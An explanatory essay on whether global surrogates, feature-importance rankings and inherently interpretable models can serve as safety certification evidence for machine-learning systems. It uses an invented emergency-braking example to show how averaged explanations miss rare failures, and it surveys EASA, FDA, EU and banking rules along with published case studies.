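# Global surrogates and interpretable models as certification evidence, and the rare failures they miss

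## What global explanations are and why certifiers look at them

A global explanation describes how a machine-learning model behaves over all the inputs it might receive. It may be a simpler model that imitates the original, a ranking of the input features by importance, or the model itself if it is simple enough for a person to read. Applicants seeking approval for a system that contains machine learning, in a car, an aircraft, a hospital or a bank, can submit such explanations as evidence that the system is safe. However, most global explanations describe what a model usually does, and an approval also has to cover what it does in rare conditions.

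### Models and black boxes

A predictive model is a function that takes numbers and returns an output. A lender's model might take an applicant's income, debts and payment history, which are called features, and return "approve" or "refuse". Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, write a model with two possible answers as f: ℝᵈ → {0,1}, which means that f takes d features and returns either 0 or 1. Developers rarely write f by hand. A training algorithm adjusts it until its outputs fit recorded examples, but this does not guarantee that a person can understand how the resulting model works.

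A black box is a model whose workings a person cannot follow. According to Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, a model can be a black box because its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because it is proprietary. Deep neural networks tend to be too complicated. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, is a black box because its vendor does not disclose how it works. In either case, an outside examiner can only feed in inputs and look at the outputs. Four trials would cover every possible input to a model with two yes-or-no features. With thirty such features there are more than a billion combinations, and many real systems have far more inputs.

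### One decision or all of them

A local explanation accounts for a single decision. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) defines the difference formally. Explaining the model means finding a comprehensible predictor that mimics the black box, such as a set of rules or a decision tree (a model that asks a series of questions about the input and gives one output at each end point, or leaf). Explaining an outcome means accounting for the black box's answer on one record.

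Local and global explanations suit different audiences. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper on financial supervision, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) treat local explanations as mainly a concern of individual customers, and global ones as a concern of model developers, validators and regulators. This makes sense for regulators because they approve a system in advance, for every decision it will go on to make, and explanations of individual decisions are a poor guide to the next one.

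Still, the difference between local and global is a matter of degree, and widening the area an explanation covers can change its content. In 2021 Poyiadzi and colleagues trained a neural network on a toy dataset, picked one point, and fitted simple linear models to the network's outputs inside circles of different sizes around that point. The first feature had a positive weight in the widest circle but a negative weight in the smaller ones, so a reader of the wide-area model would have got the direction of that feature's effect at the central point backwards. The reversal comes from averaging over a region where the network behaves in more than one way, and a newer network would be just as prone to it.

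### Three forms of global evidence

A global surrogate is a simple model trained to imitate a black box's outputs over all its inputs. To build one, developers collect inputs, run the black box on them, and fit the simple model to the black box's outputs instead of to actual outcomes. For the lender, the result might be a decision tree with one question, "Are debts more than half of income?" Fidelity measures how closely the surrogate's outputs match the black box's on a stated set of inputs.

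An inherently interpretable model makes the decisions itself, and people can read how it does so. For example, a lender's software might apply a rule that refuses everyone with two missed payments in the past year. How simple such a model has to be is a matter of judgement. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, would reserve "entirely interpretable" for the very simplest models, such as very short decision trees.

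Aggregate feature importance is a score for how much a feature affects the model's outputs or accuracy, averaged over many cases. The lender might report that payment history matters most, then income, and that postcode hardly matters. Some of these scores are built from local explanations. According to *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), practitioners can average the results of most local methods over a dataset to describe the model's general behaviour.

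A surrogate is a separate model that describes the deployed one, while an interpretable model is itself deployed. They are easy to confuse because both may be the same small decision tree. Suppose a lender uses a neural network, and a surrogate tree wrongly predicts the network's decision about an applicant. The network still makes the decision, so anyone who relied on the tree has been misinformed. If the lender uses the tree itself to make decisions, a reader may find its rule stupid or unfair but will not be misinformed about what the rule is.

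Rudin argues that a surrogate completely faithful to the black box would be equal to it, which would make the black box unnecessary. Any useful surrogate therefore differs from the original somewhere. Even a surrogate that matches the outputs can mislead about how the original produces them. Rudin's example is the 2016 analysis of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a linear model to the tool's scores, found that this model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin answers that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce the scores of one that uses only age and criminal history. ProPublica's linear model could not show whether COMPAS used race beyond those correlations.

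Ten years later, *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in a much larger comparison. It tested 12 methods for turning a random forest (a model that pools the outputs of many decision trees) into something readable, on 11 simulated settings and 67 benchmark datasets. No method was best on every objective. When the task was to predict a number, SLIM was the strongest all-round choice for matching the forest's predictions, while NodeHarvest and SIRUS stood out for resembling its structure. A certifier therefore cannot use a close match in outputs to infer which inputs the deployed model responds to.

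### Certification, operating conditions and edge cases

In certification, an authority accepts that a product meets a stated standard and may go into use. In many industries, the applicant has to argue for this in a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry defines this as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Where the law requires a safety case, as it often does in transport and for medical devices, the regulator must be satisfied with the argument before it grants the certificate.

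A system's safety depends on its operating environment. A lane-keeping system may be safe on a dry motorway and lethal on an icy country road. The operating conditions are the stated range of situations in which people may use the approved system. Engineers in aviation and driving call this range the operational design domain. The British Standards Institution's vocabulary *Connected and automated mobility* (2023) lists environment, geography and time of day as typical restrictions.

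An edge case is an input that the operating conditions allow but that is rare or absent in the data. Usage varies. BSI uses "edge case" only for a single rare but plausible value and calls a rare combination of values a "corner case". *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more loosely, for rare and unexpected situations. Participants at a workshop on edge cases held by ARCADE (2021), a European project on automated driving, noted that an industry specification and a United Nations working group had adopted different definitions.

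The workshop also recorded a substantive disagreement about how to find edge cases. Some engineers try to deduce them in advance through comprehensive analysis of the system. Others hold that new edge cases are unforeseeable by definition, and that engineers find them by monitoring vehicles on the road. If the second group is right, certification has a problem, because approval comes before most of the monitoring.

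### Why tests alone do not satisfy certifiers

Traditional approval relies heavily on testing. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, give the example of an aircraft, whose makers test each component on the ground and then fly the whole machine before it enters service. Good test results for a machine-learning model don't show how the model got them. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Molnar's textbook, gives older examples of models that used the wrong cues. A whale detector from 2013 relied on artifacts in the audio files instead of the sounds of whales, and an image classifier described in 2019 relied on text in the pictures. Neither flaw lowered the model's score on its test data, presumably because the test data contained the same kinds of artifacts and text. Vinuesa and colleagues observe that AI models still tend to overfit common situations and miss rare ones.

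Vinuesa and colleagues liken explanations to the structural inspection of a building or an airframe. Unlike a record of past performance, an inspection can show why the structure holds up. They want regulators to move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding". They expect this to help most with rare, high-impact events, because a model that has learned the physical mechanism is more likely to produce sensible outputs in conditions that no test covered.

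*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of how organisations manage machine learning in live use, finds that some developers already include explanations as evidence in clinical safety cases. It also finds explanations used alongside runtime monitoring, human review and formal verification across safety-critical fields. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that, whatever an industry officially requires, a supervisor is unlikely to trust the results of a model that nobody can understand.

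The argument from understanding is reasonable, but so far it is a proposal. Vinuesa and colleagues set out a framework but do not report any system certified with it. They also warn that explanations can be illusory and need their own validation. Their framework calls for explanations that engineers examine under stress, in extreme events and outside the usual range of data. A surrogate or importance ranking computed over ordinary data differs from this, and there is no reason to expect the same benefits from it.

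### The braking example

A small invented example makes the problem concrete. An emergency braking model receives two inputs. One is t, the time to collision: the number of seconds until the car hits the obstacle ahead if nothing changes. The other is s, a sensor-fault flag, which is 1 when the car's electronics have detected a faulty sensor and 0 otherwise. The car ought to brake whenever t is under 2. What the model computes is this:

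f(t, s) = 1 (brake) if t < 2 and s = 0; otherwise f(t, s) = 0 (do not brake).

When the flag is on, the model never brakes. Suppose this function is inside a neural network that the certifier cannot read, and the operating conditions allow driving with the flag on. A missed braking then counts as a failure of the approved system.

The car needs to brake in 10% of cases. The flag is on in 1 case out of 10,000, independently of whether the car needs to brake. A failure requires both, which has probability 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00001, or 1 case in 100,000. A million cases divide as follows.

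| Time to collision | Fault flag | Cases per million | Car should brake | Model brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 2 seconds | off | 99,990 | yes | yes |
| under 2 seconds | on | 10 | yes | **no** |
| 2 seconds or more | off | 899,910 | no | no |
| 2 seconds or more | on | 90 | no | no |

The applicant offers the explanation that "it brakes when a collision is under 2 seconds away". This is correct in 999,990 cases out of a million and wrong in the other ten, which are all the cases in which the car needs to brake and does not. The explanation is short and is what an engineer would hope to hear. The applicant could have reached it honestly, since a small decision tree fitted to the model's outputs on ordinary driving data would very probably contain only that test.

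Random testing would probably not reveal them either, because a test of 10,000 randomly drawn cases has about a 90% chance of containing no failure. Yet a fleet that meets a million cases a day would fail ten times a day on average. That average understates the risk for a car whose flag has come on and stayed on, because its emergency brake no longer works at all. A regulator might conceivably accept one failure in 100,000 from a system that only backs up an attentive driver, but it cannot make that decision unless someone tells it about the risk.

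The explanation misses the failure because it weights each situation by how often it occurs. *Methods Overview* points out that global methods often amount to expected values over the distribution of the data. Ten cases in a million get a weight of 0.00001, whether the result was a scratched bumper or a death. An importance ranking would accurately describe the average by putting the time to collision far ahead and the fault flag close to zero.

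If the deployed model were itself a readable list of rules, the certifier could see the line "if the fault flag is on, do not brake". She might not recognise it as dangerous, since a designer might have a good reason not to brake based on a broken sensor's reading. A local explanation of any one of the ten failures would also expose the problem by showing that the car would have braked had the flag been off. But someone would have to find a failure before asking for an explanation of it.

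## What certification asks an explanation to show

An assessor does better to write down what the system must do, in which operating conditions, and how often it may fail before she reads the applicant's explanation. She can then ask whether the explanation is relevant to these requirements. If she reads it first, she will probably end up checking whether it is accurate instead, and an explanation such as "it brakes when a collision is under 2 seconds away" is nearly always accurate.

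### Writing the claim first

Developers are supposed to decide what a safety case must show before they choose the evidence for it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the common division of a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test result, and an argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. *Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) sets out a six-step method in which developers first state the goal and its basis, then work out how to argue for it, and identify the evidence last.

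The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) gave similar advice to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September. It suggested asking applicants for the system's intended function, operating limits, human role, data sources, validation evidence and monitoring plans before discussing any detailed route to approval. One of its questions is whether the validation evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions". EASA's list of questions covers explanations separately, under the human role, with alerts and training.

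For the braking model, the claim might read, "Whenever a collision is under 2 seconds away, with the fault flag on or off, the model orders the car to brake, failing less often than the agreed rate." The claim covers both flag settings because the operating conditions allow driving with the flag on. The applicant's explanation doesn't mention the flag, so it can't support this claim, and the assessor can see that even if she has no suspicions about the model. If she had started from the explanation, she might have settled for the claim that the model brakes when a collision is near, which the applicant has more or less shown.

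### How rarely a system may fail

Aviation has unusually explicit safety targets. AMC 25.1309, EASA's guidance on its certification rules for large aeroplanes, ties the tolerable probability of a failure to how severe its effects would be.

| Severity | Typical effect | Tolerable probability per flight hour | Matching assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | about 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) or less | A |
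| Hazardous | serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a large loss of safety margin | about 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) or less | B |
| Major | a significant loss of safety margin, possibly with injuries | about 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) or less | C |
| Minor | a slight loss of safety margin | no calculation required | D |

These probabilities suit parts that wear out or break at random. A design error in software is there from the start, and engineers have no agreed way to assign it a probability. Authorities therefore give software a development assurance level, which determines how much checking the developer must do. A machine-learning model fits this division badly because it is software but also has a measurable error rate.

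Car regulators don't use this table, but it gives a scale for the braking example. If a car meets one case an hour, the model fails once in 100,000 hours on average, which is right at the limit for a major failure and 10,000 times the limit for a catastrophic one. The same model would meet the catastrophic limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour only if the fault flag were on in no more than 1 case in 100 million, since 0.1 × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁹.

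The target therefore sets how rare a condition has to be before the assessor can ignore it. If failure is certain whenever the condition coincides with a need to brake, the target for major failures lets her tolerate a condition that arises in 1 case in 10,000, provided no other such conditions add to the total. Under the target for catastrophic failures, she has to consider conditions 10,000 times rarer. Ordinary driving data will hardly ever contain them, and no realistic number of test drives could rule them out.

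Aviation rules also forbid designs in which any single failure could cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure. One faulty sensor is enough to disable this car's emergency brake. If losing the brake counted as catastrophic, an aviation assessor could reject the design without calculating the probability of the failure. She would first need to know what the model does when the flag is on.

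### What EASA wants from explanations

Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. The definition does not prescribe a form, so a decision tree, an importance ranking or a paragraph of plain English could in principle qualify.

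EASA separates explanations by audience. Pilots and air traffic controllers need "operational" explanations, which help them anticipate what the system will do and understand what it has just done. Developers, certifiers and accident investigators want a much more detailed view of the model's inner workings. As in banking, global explanations are meant mainly for these specialists. A dashboard message saying "braking: obstacle ahead" might serve a driver well, but it would be out of place as certification evidence.

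EASA's ambitious list of what the specialists need includes causal relationships between inputs and outputs, the boundaries of the model, undesirable bias, and errors or "poor performance in some areas of the input space". Driving with the fault flag on is one such area. An explanation that did what EASA hopes for would help the certifier find it, but a surrogate fitted to ordinary driving would direct her attention away from it. EASA gives these needs as a reason for wanting explanations, but it does not set a pass mark or specify how small an area an explanation has to identify.

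The concept paper's formal objectives are more procedural. Applicants should list everyone other than the end users who needs an explanation, and what each needs it for. At a minimum, EASA expects those needs to include strengthening the link between inputs and outputs, detecting leftover bias, and supporting the "absence of unintended behaviours". To show that a behaviour is absent, an applicant has to make a claim that covers every input the operating conditions allow, and an average can't support such a claim.

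EASA does not let explanations replace other evidence. It requires "learning assurance", a planned programme to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model copes with new and disturbed inputs. EASA considers explainability impractical without learning assurance, but concedes that complex models such as neural networks may still not be transparent enough with it. A separate part of its framework covers how to reduce the risk that remains when nobody can fully explain how a model works.

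Issue 2 also contains rules for a different kind of surrogate model, the fast machine-learned imitation that aircraft engineers often use in place of a slow physics simulation. EASA wants the applicant to establish how accurate the original simulation is, hold the surrogate to the same standard or compensate for the shortfall, and document and mitigate the uncertainty the surrogate adds. It warns that abrupt jumps in the original can make a good surrogate hard to build.

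These engineering surrogates calculate results and do not explain a black box, so the objectives don't formally cover an explanatory decision tree. A certifier could still sensibly apply the objectives to such a tree. The braking model has this sort of abrupt jump. When a collision is less than 2 seconds away, its output drops from 1 to 0 as soon as the flag comes on.

### Where EASA will accept machine learning

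EASA's stronger safeguard is to keep machine learning out of the most critical functions. Under Issue 2, it will initially accept supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) only if the AI components contain no items at assurance level A or B, or at the equivalent levels in air traffic management. It will accept unsupervised learning, which trains without known answers, only at level D. A very good explanation doesn't exempt an applicant from these limits. EASA set them because there is little operating experience and there are no accepted methods yet for meeting some of the harder objectives at the highest levels.

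It is less clear whether this limit will last. EASA (2026) released a draft Issue 3 in June and invited comments until 12 August. The draft covers reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. EASA's announcement does not mention the bar on levels A and B.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft's opening chapters, describes one way EASA may relax its demands. The agency could lower the assurance level by one for a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures or below a set floor. According to the essay, off-the-shelf models such as large language models would still face strict limits on criticality. EASA was still calling Issue 3 a proposal in September, so Issue 2 remained its latest finished guidance.

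Neither concept paper is binding. The rules that will bind applicants start with NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that EASA published on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, responding to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's terms of reference for the work, takes Issue 2 as the starting point, so Issue 2's account of explainability is likely to matter for some time.

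Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A planned second proposal would adapt the general standards to individual areas of aviation. EASA had planned it for 2026, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, but Ryan described it as still to come.

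In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that the first proposal initially limits the criticality of AI systems and prevents safety-related ones from learning in service. This ban makes explanations more useful, since an explanation of a model that keeps changing would soon be out of date.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter rule than EASA, which would tolerate some opacity in less critical functions. The association told Halldale that black boxes are unsuitable for safety-critical aviation if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. This rule is simpler, but an assessor would still have to decide what counts as understanding. An applicant could argue that a surrogate tree makes the braking network understandable, and if the assessor agreed, the network would pass despite its fault.

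### Medicine, EU law and banking

Other regulators also ask for explanations, but none of those below accepts one as proof of safety. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies mainly on evidence of how a medical device performs. The transparency principles it issued with Canadian and British regulators in June 2024 include a model's logic in the information to communicate to users, but only "when available". Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, drew three objectives from the FDA and an international forum of device regulators: good measured performance, correctly built software, and clinically meaningful outputs. They saw a role for explanations only in the third. Since 2016, US law has excluded some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device if, among other conditions,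 the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A good enough explanation can therefore help a product avoid FDA review without proving that the product is safe.

Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, developers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret and properly use their outputs. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks and, where applicable, information that helps to explain its outputs. The Act does not name an explanation method, and it makes accuracy and robustness separate duties, so an explanation can't satisfy them. As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them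 to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The Act leaves cars and aircraft to their own safety legislation, so the duties would apply to the braking model only through vehicle rules.

Bank supervisors worry more about losses than injuries. In its 2023 statement on model risk, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority tells banks to sort their models into tiers by importance and complexity, and a model that is hard to explain can count as more complex. A bank may use a model it can't fully explain, but a higher tier brings more demanding validation, and where weaknesses remain the bank can restrict the model's use or adjust its outputs. The regulator does not prescribe a form of explanation, and it expects banks to test models as well as describe them. A description of average behaviour is more useful to a lender than to a carmaker, because ten bad loans in a million cost very little.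 But such a description would still hide a weakness that affects thousands of loans at once in a recession.

### Explanations inside a safety case

An applicant has to say which narrower claim an explanation supports, since an explanation does not prove safety. Safety engineers often do this with an argument pattern, a reusable template of the claims, evidence and context that a convincing case must contain. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Systems* (Ward and Habli, 2020) provides one. Its top-level claim is that the model is interpretable enough for its intended context. The applicant supports this claim by showing that the method and format of explanation suit the time, setting and audience.

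A certifier examining the braking model needs the explanation before approval, will use it in an office, and can read a decision tree. Under the pattern, the applicant could not simply reuse an explanation written for drivers. But the pattern's top-level claim is about interpretability, which is only part of the case for safety. A tree that omits the fault flag could satisfy the whole pattern unless the assessor accepts a method as right only if it is faithful when the flag is on.

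In 2021, Jia and colleagues tried out several methods in a partial safety case for a neural network that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a mechanical ventilator within the next hour. A patient who comes off too early may need the breathing tube put back urgently, and one who stays on too long risks complications such as pneumonia. The safety requirement was that the prediction of readiness be "timely".

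Jia and colleagues first had to justify using a network. They compared models by the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model separates two groups. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The network scored 0.923, logistic regression 0.827 and a decision tree 0.808. They chose the network and planned to explain it afterwards. The comparison supported the claim that they had weighed performance against explainability. Others could reasonably weigh them differently, and the researchers say that logistic regression would be the right choice if being able to read the model mattered more.

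Their first use of an explanation method was to debug the training data. Some patients in the records had needed the tube again within 48 hours, perhaps because doctors had removed it too soon. The researchers trained one network with these patients and one without, then picked a test patient about whom the two networks disagreed. The network trained without them correctly predicted that this patient should stay on the ventilator. To see which training records were responsible for the other network's error, the researchers used influence functions, which estimate how the error on a test case would change if one training record counted for slightly more:

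influence = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(training record)

Here ∇L is the direction of change in the model's parameters that increases the error on a record fastest, and H describes how the total error curves around the current parameters. A positive result means that the training record makes the prediction for the test patient worse. Three of the patients who had needed the tube again were among the 15 most harmful records, and the researchers excluded all patients who had needed it again from training. This supported the claim that their choice of trained model respected the safety requirement. Their reasoning is plausible, because such records could teach the network to recommend removal too early. But the detailed evidence concerns a single test patient, and a certifier would want to know how the final network performs on patients like those excluded, for whom removing the tube went wrong.

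The researchers used aggregate feature importance to support the claim that the network relies on sound clinical factors. They scored each feature with DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activity on a patient with its activity on a reference input, and averaged the scores over the whole dataset. Level of sedation scored highest, followed by the share of oxygen in the air supplied, the ventilator's mode and two airway pressures. Ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero. The ranking broadly matched clinicians' views and a published checklist for weaning patients.

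Jia and colleagues prefer a ranking of factors to a set of rules because doctors find it easier to agree on which factors matter than on exact rules, and an individual doctor may distrust a rule even if it is 100% accurate on the test data. They are probably right, but doctors agree more easily on a ranking because it commits the applicant to less. "Time to collision matters most" is true of the faulty braking model and would also be true of a repaired one. A rule for when the car brakes is at least specific enough that someone could find a counterexample.

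To assess robustness, the researchers generated three counterfactuals, altered versions of one patient's record that flip the network's prediction. The original record scored 0.93, where anything above 0.5 predicts that the patient stays on the ventilator. The counterfactuals lowered the score to 0.44, 0.17 and 0.36. Each changed at least five of the 25 features, which the researchers took as a sign that small disturbances would not flip the prediction for this patient. They acknowledge that one patient can't establish the model's robustness. Three counterfactuals also can't rule out that a smaller change, which the method didn't find, would flip the prediction.

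Jia and colleagues concluded that explanations were a valuable part of the safety case but insufficient on their own. They left the claims about data quality and correctly built software undeveloped, and noted that approval would often require clinical trials. They also noted that researchers have no agreed measure of a good explanation, and that two evaluations had reached different conclusions about the same method. As Rudin had argued, an explanation added afterwards can't be completely faithful to the model.

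Even accurate explanations would have another limitation. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, observe that these methods describe how a model behaves but don't justify the behaviour. A ranking can show that a network gives sedation a lot of weight, but doctors have to judge whether it should. McDermid and colleagues add that people will place unjustified trust in an explanation that looks more rigorous or complete than it is. In the York study, clinicians could compare the ranking with what they already knew about weaning patients. Rare conditions are harder to check this way because the expert may have little experience of them.

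More recent work has not removed these limits. Lee and colleagues wrote in 2026 that people still can't interpret the internal mechanisms of large neural networks in causal terms, and that safety arguments that depend on understanding each component don't fully apply to these networks. Their catalogue of arguments for AI safety cases includes causal and explanatory arguments, alongside arguments from risk, comparison and formal demonstration.

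### Explanations as a route to certification

In January 2026, Vinuesa and colleagues proposed explainability as a pathway to formal certification, in a framework that combines it with evidence of performance. Explanations would have a larger role than they did in the York study. Engineers would examine explanations under stress, compare them with physical laws and established knowledge of the field, and treat inconsistent explanations as a sign that the model is uncertain.

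The York researchers made a similar comparison with established knowledge by showing their ranking to clinicians. The stress tests are the main addition, and Vinuesa and colleagues expect them to reveal some failures long before ordinary performance scores do. They also accept that a faithful explanation is no use for certification if regulators can't interpret it.

Some parts of this framework would work better than others on the braking model. With the fault flag on, the model's output is 0 whatever the time to collision, so an engineer checking explanations of those cases for inconsistency would find none and might conclude that the model is confident. A comparison with the basic rule that a car must brake when a collision is near would reveal the fault immediately, but only if the engineers had included cases with the flag on. Vinuesa and colleagues do not say how to choose the conditions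 for a stress test, although for this model the assessor's written claim already names the condition that matters.

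## Using a model that people can read instead of a black box

EASA and the York researchers ask how best to explain a model that nobody can read. Rudin thinks developers should not use such a model for high-stakes decisions if a readable one would do. This appeals to a certifier, who could then examine the model itself instead of an explanation of it. But the certifier would still have to notice the model's flaws, and people are worse at this than one might hope.

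### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that an explanation matching the black box everywhere could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong about the black box in the other 10%, and someone relying on it for a particular decision generally can't tell whether that decision is in the 10%. Rudin concludes that this person has no good reason to trust either the explanation or the black box.

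For example, a surrogate tree for the braking network that checks only whether a collision is under 2 seconds away differs from the network in ten cases per million. Adding a check of the fault flag would make the tree match the network in every case, but then the carmaker might as well install the tree instead of the network.

The imperfection of explanations is not enough reason to give up black boxes, because an imperfect explanation might be good enough if people knew where its errors were and those errors were harmless. Rudin's argument also depends on the premise that a readable model of about the same accuracy usually exists. Some of her evidence comes from practice. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more from interpreting its results, correcting the data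 and trying again. The organizers of a 2018 credit-scoring competition told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards, but readable models performed just as well and one of them won a prize.

Rudin argues on theoretical grounds that a finite dataset rarely has one clearly best model, because many quite different models may fit it almost equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. This makes it plausible that accurate readable models are common, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for a given problem.

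Readable models also make some ordinary mistakes easier to catch. The COMPAS score depends on more than 130 factors that people enter from a survey. If they mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of surveys will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). The score also doesn't account for how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know they have to. Judges could see the omission if they could read the model.

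Rudin suggests two possible rules for high-stakes uses. The stronger would forbid a black box wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. The weaker would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are. A certifier could adopt the weaker rule easily, since a careful developer would make that comparison anyway. Rudin accepts that companies find it hard to profit from a model anyone can copy, and that readable models take more computing and expertise to build, but she thinks the extra work costs less than a flawed model would.

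### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

A more complex model can be more accurate than a readable one when the true relationship is complex and there are enough data across the range of each input, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of the field. In the York ventilator study, the network clearly outscored both simple models. Rudin might object to the choice of simple models, since she criticizes studies that compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with a modern neural network and conclude that readable models perform worse.

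Newer readable models do much better on tabular data, which has one case per row and one feature per column. One of the strongest is the explainable boosting machine, an additive model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six methods on 40 datasets, using the same measure as the York study. The explainable boosting machine averaged 0.9188, slightly ahead of LightGBM (0.9174) and XGBoost (0.9168), two leading black-box methods that combine many decision trees. Its lead came from 16 synthetic datasets, and the averages imply that the three methods were nearly equal on the other 24.

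A large medical comparison was just as close. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), the explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430 and the best black box 0.8440. The readable model processed the test set of 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while the black box needed 19 minutes on a graphics processor. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for an equation that fits the data, were the best at predicting numbers.

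Other results are less favourable. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) finds that plain additive models still perform worse than XGBoost. Its method, which lets a feature's curve change with the values of other features, closes a median of 37% of the gap when predicting numbers and 31% when predicting categories. Black boxes are also improving. *TabArena* (2025) ran 16 models on 51 datasets and found that some neural networks now match or beat the tree-based methods that readable models usually compete with.

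*A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support* (Zapata Gonzalez, 2026) limits the optimistic claim to tabular data and excludes images and language. Researchers have built image-recognition networks with some readable parts. A short decision tree can decide whether to brake based on a time to collision and a fault flag, but it can't replace the whole system that finds obstacles in camera images.

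A tie in accuracy is little evidence about rare failures. In the heart study, the readable model counted as no worse if it scored within 0.005 of its rival. If the carmaker repaired the braking model to ignore the fault flag, the model would be right in ten more cases per million, which would raise its accuracy by 0.00001, far less than that margin. A tie therefore removes one reason to prefer a black box, but the certifier still has to check the readable model herself.

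### Reading a tree, a score and a set of curves

Sparse decision trees and short lists of rules are the easiest models to read. Rudin gives a list that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The list's error rates were similar to those of COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida.

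Each rule applies only to people whom the earlier rules did not cover. A reviewer should look hardest at the last line, because it covers everyone the other rules do not. In this list, a 19-year-old woman with three prior offences reaches the last line and gets "no arrest", while an earlier rule covers a 21-year-old woman with two. People can argue about whether that makes sense, which they could not do with COMPAS.

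The algorithm behind the list keeps it short by minimising this sum:

share of training cases predicted wrongly + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it corrects at least 1% of cases. This is dangerous where rare conditions matter. Suppose the car should brake at 3 seconds instead of 2 when the fault flag is on, because the car's readings are less reliable then. A rule for this could correct at most 1 case in 10,000, so any λ above 0.0001 would exclude it, and a reviewer could not tell from the list that a rule was missing.

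A points-based score adds up whole numbers and converts the total to a risk. Another of Rudin's examples estimates the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison. It adds points for prior arrests and for being 18 to 24 on release, and subtracts one for being 40 or over.

| Total points | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

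A 22-year-old gets one point for having two prior arrests and one for her age, so her risk is 73.1%. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 0, for a risk of 26.9%. A reviewer can check the sign and size of every item and work out every possible total by hand. The faulty braking model would also fit this format. It would give 1 point for a collision under 2 seconds away and −1 for the fault flag, and order braking if the total is 1, so a reviewer would find the minus sign beside the flag hard to overlook.

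An additive model replaces the points with curves. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper on predicting patients' risks, write it in this general form:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

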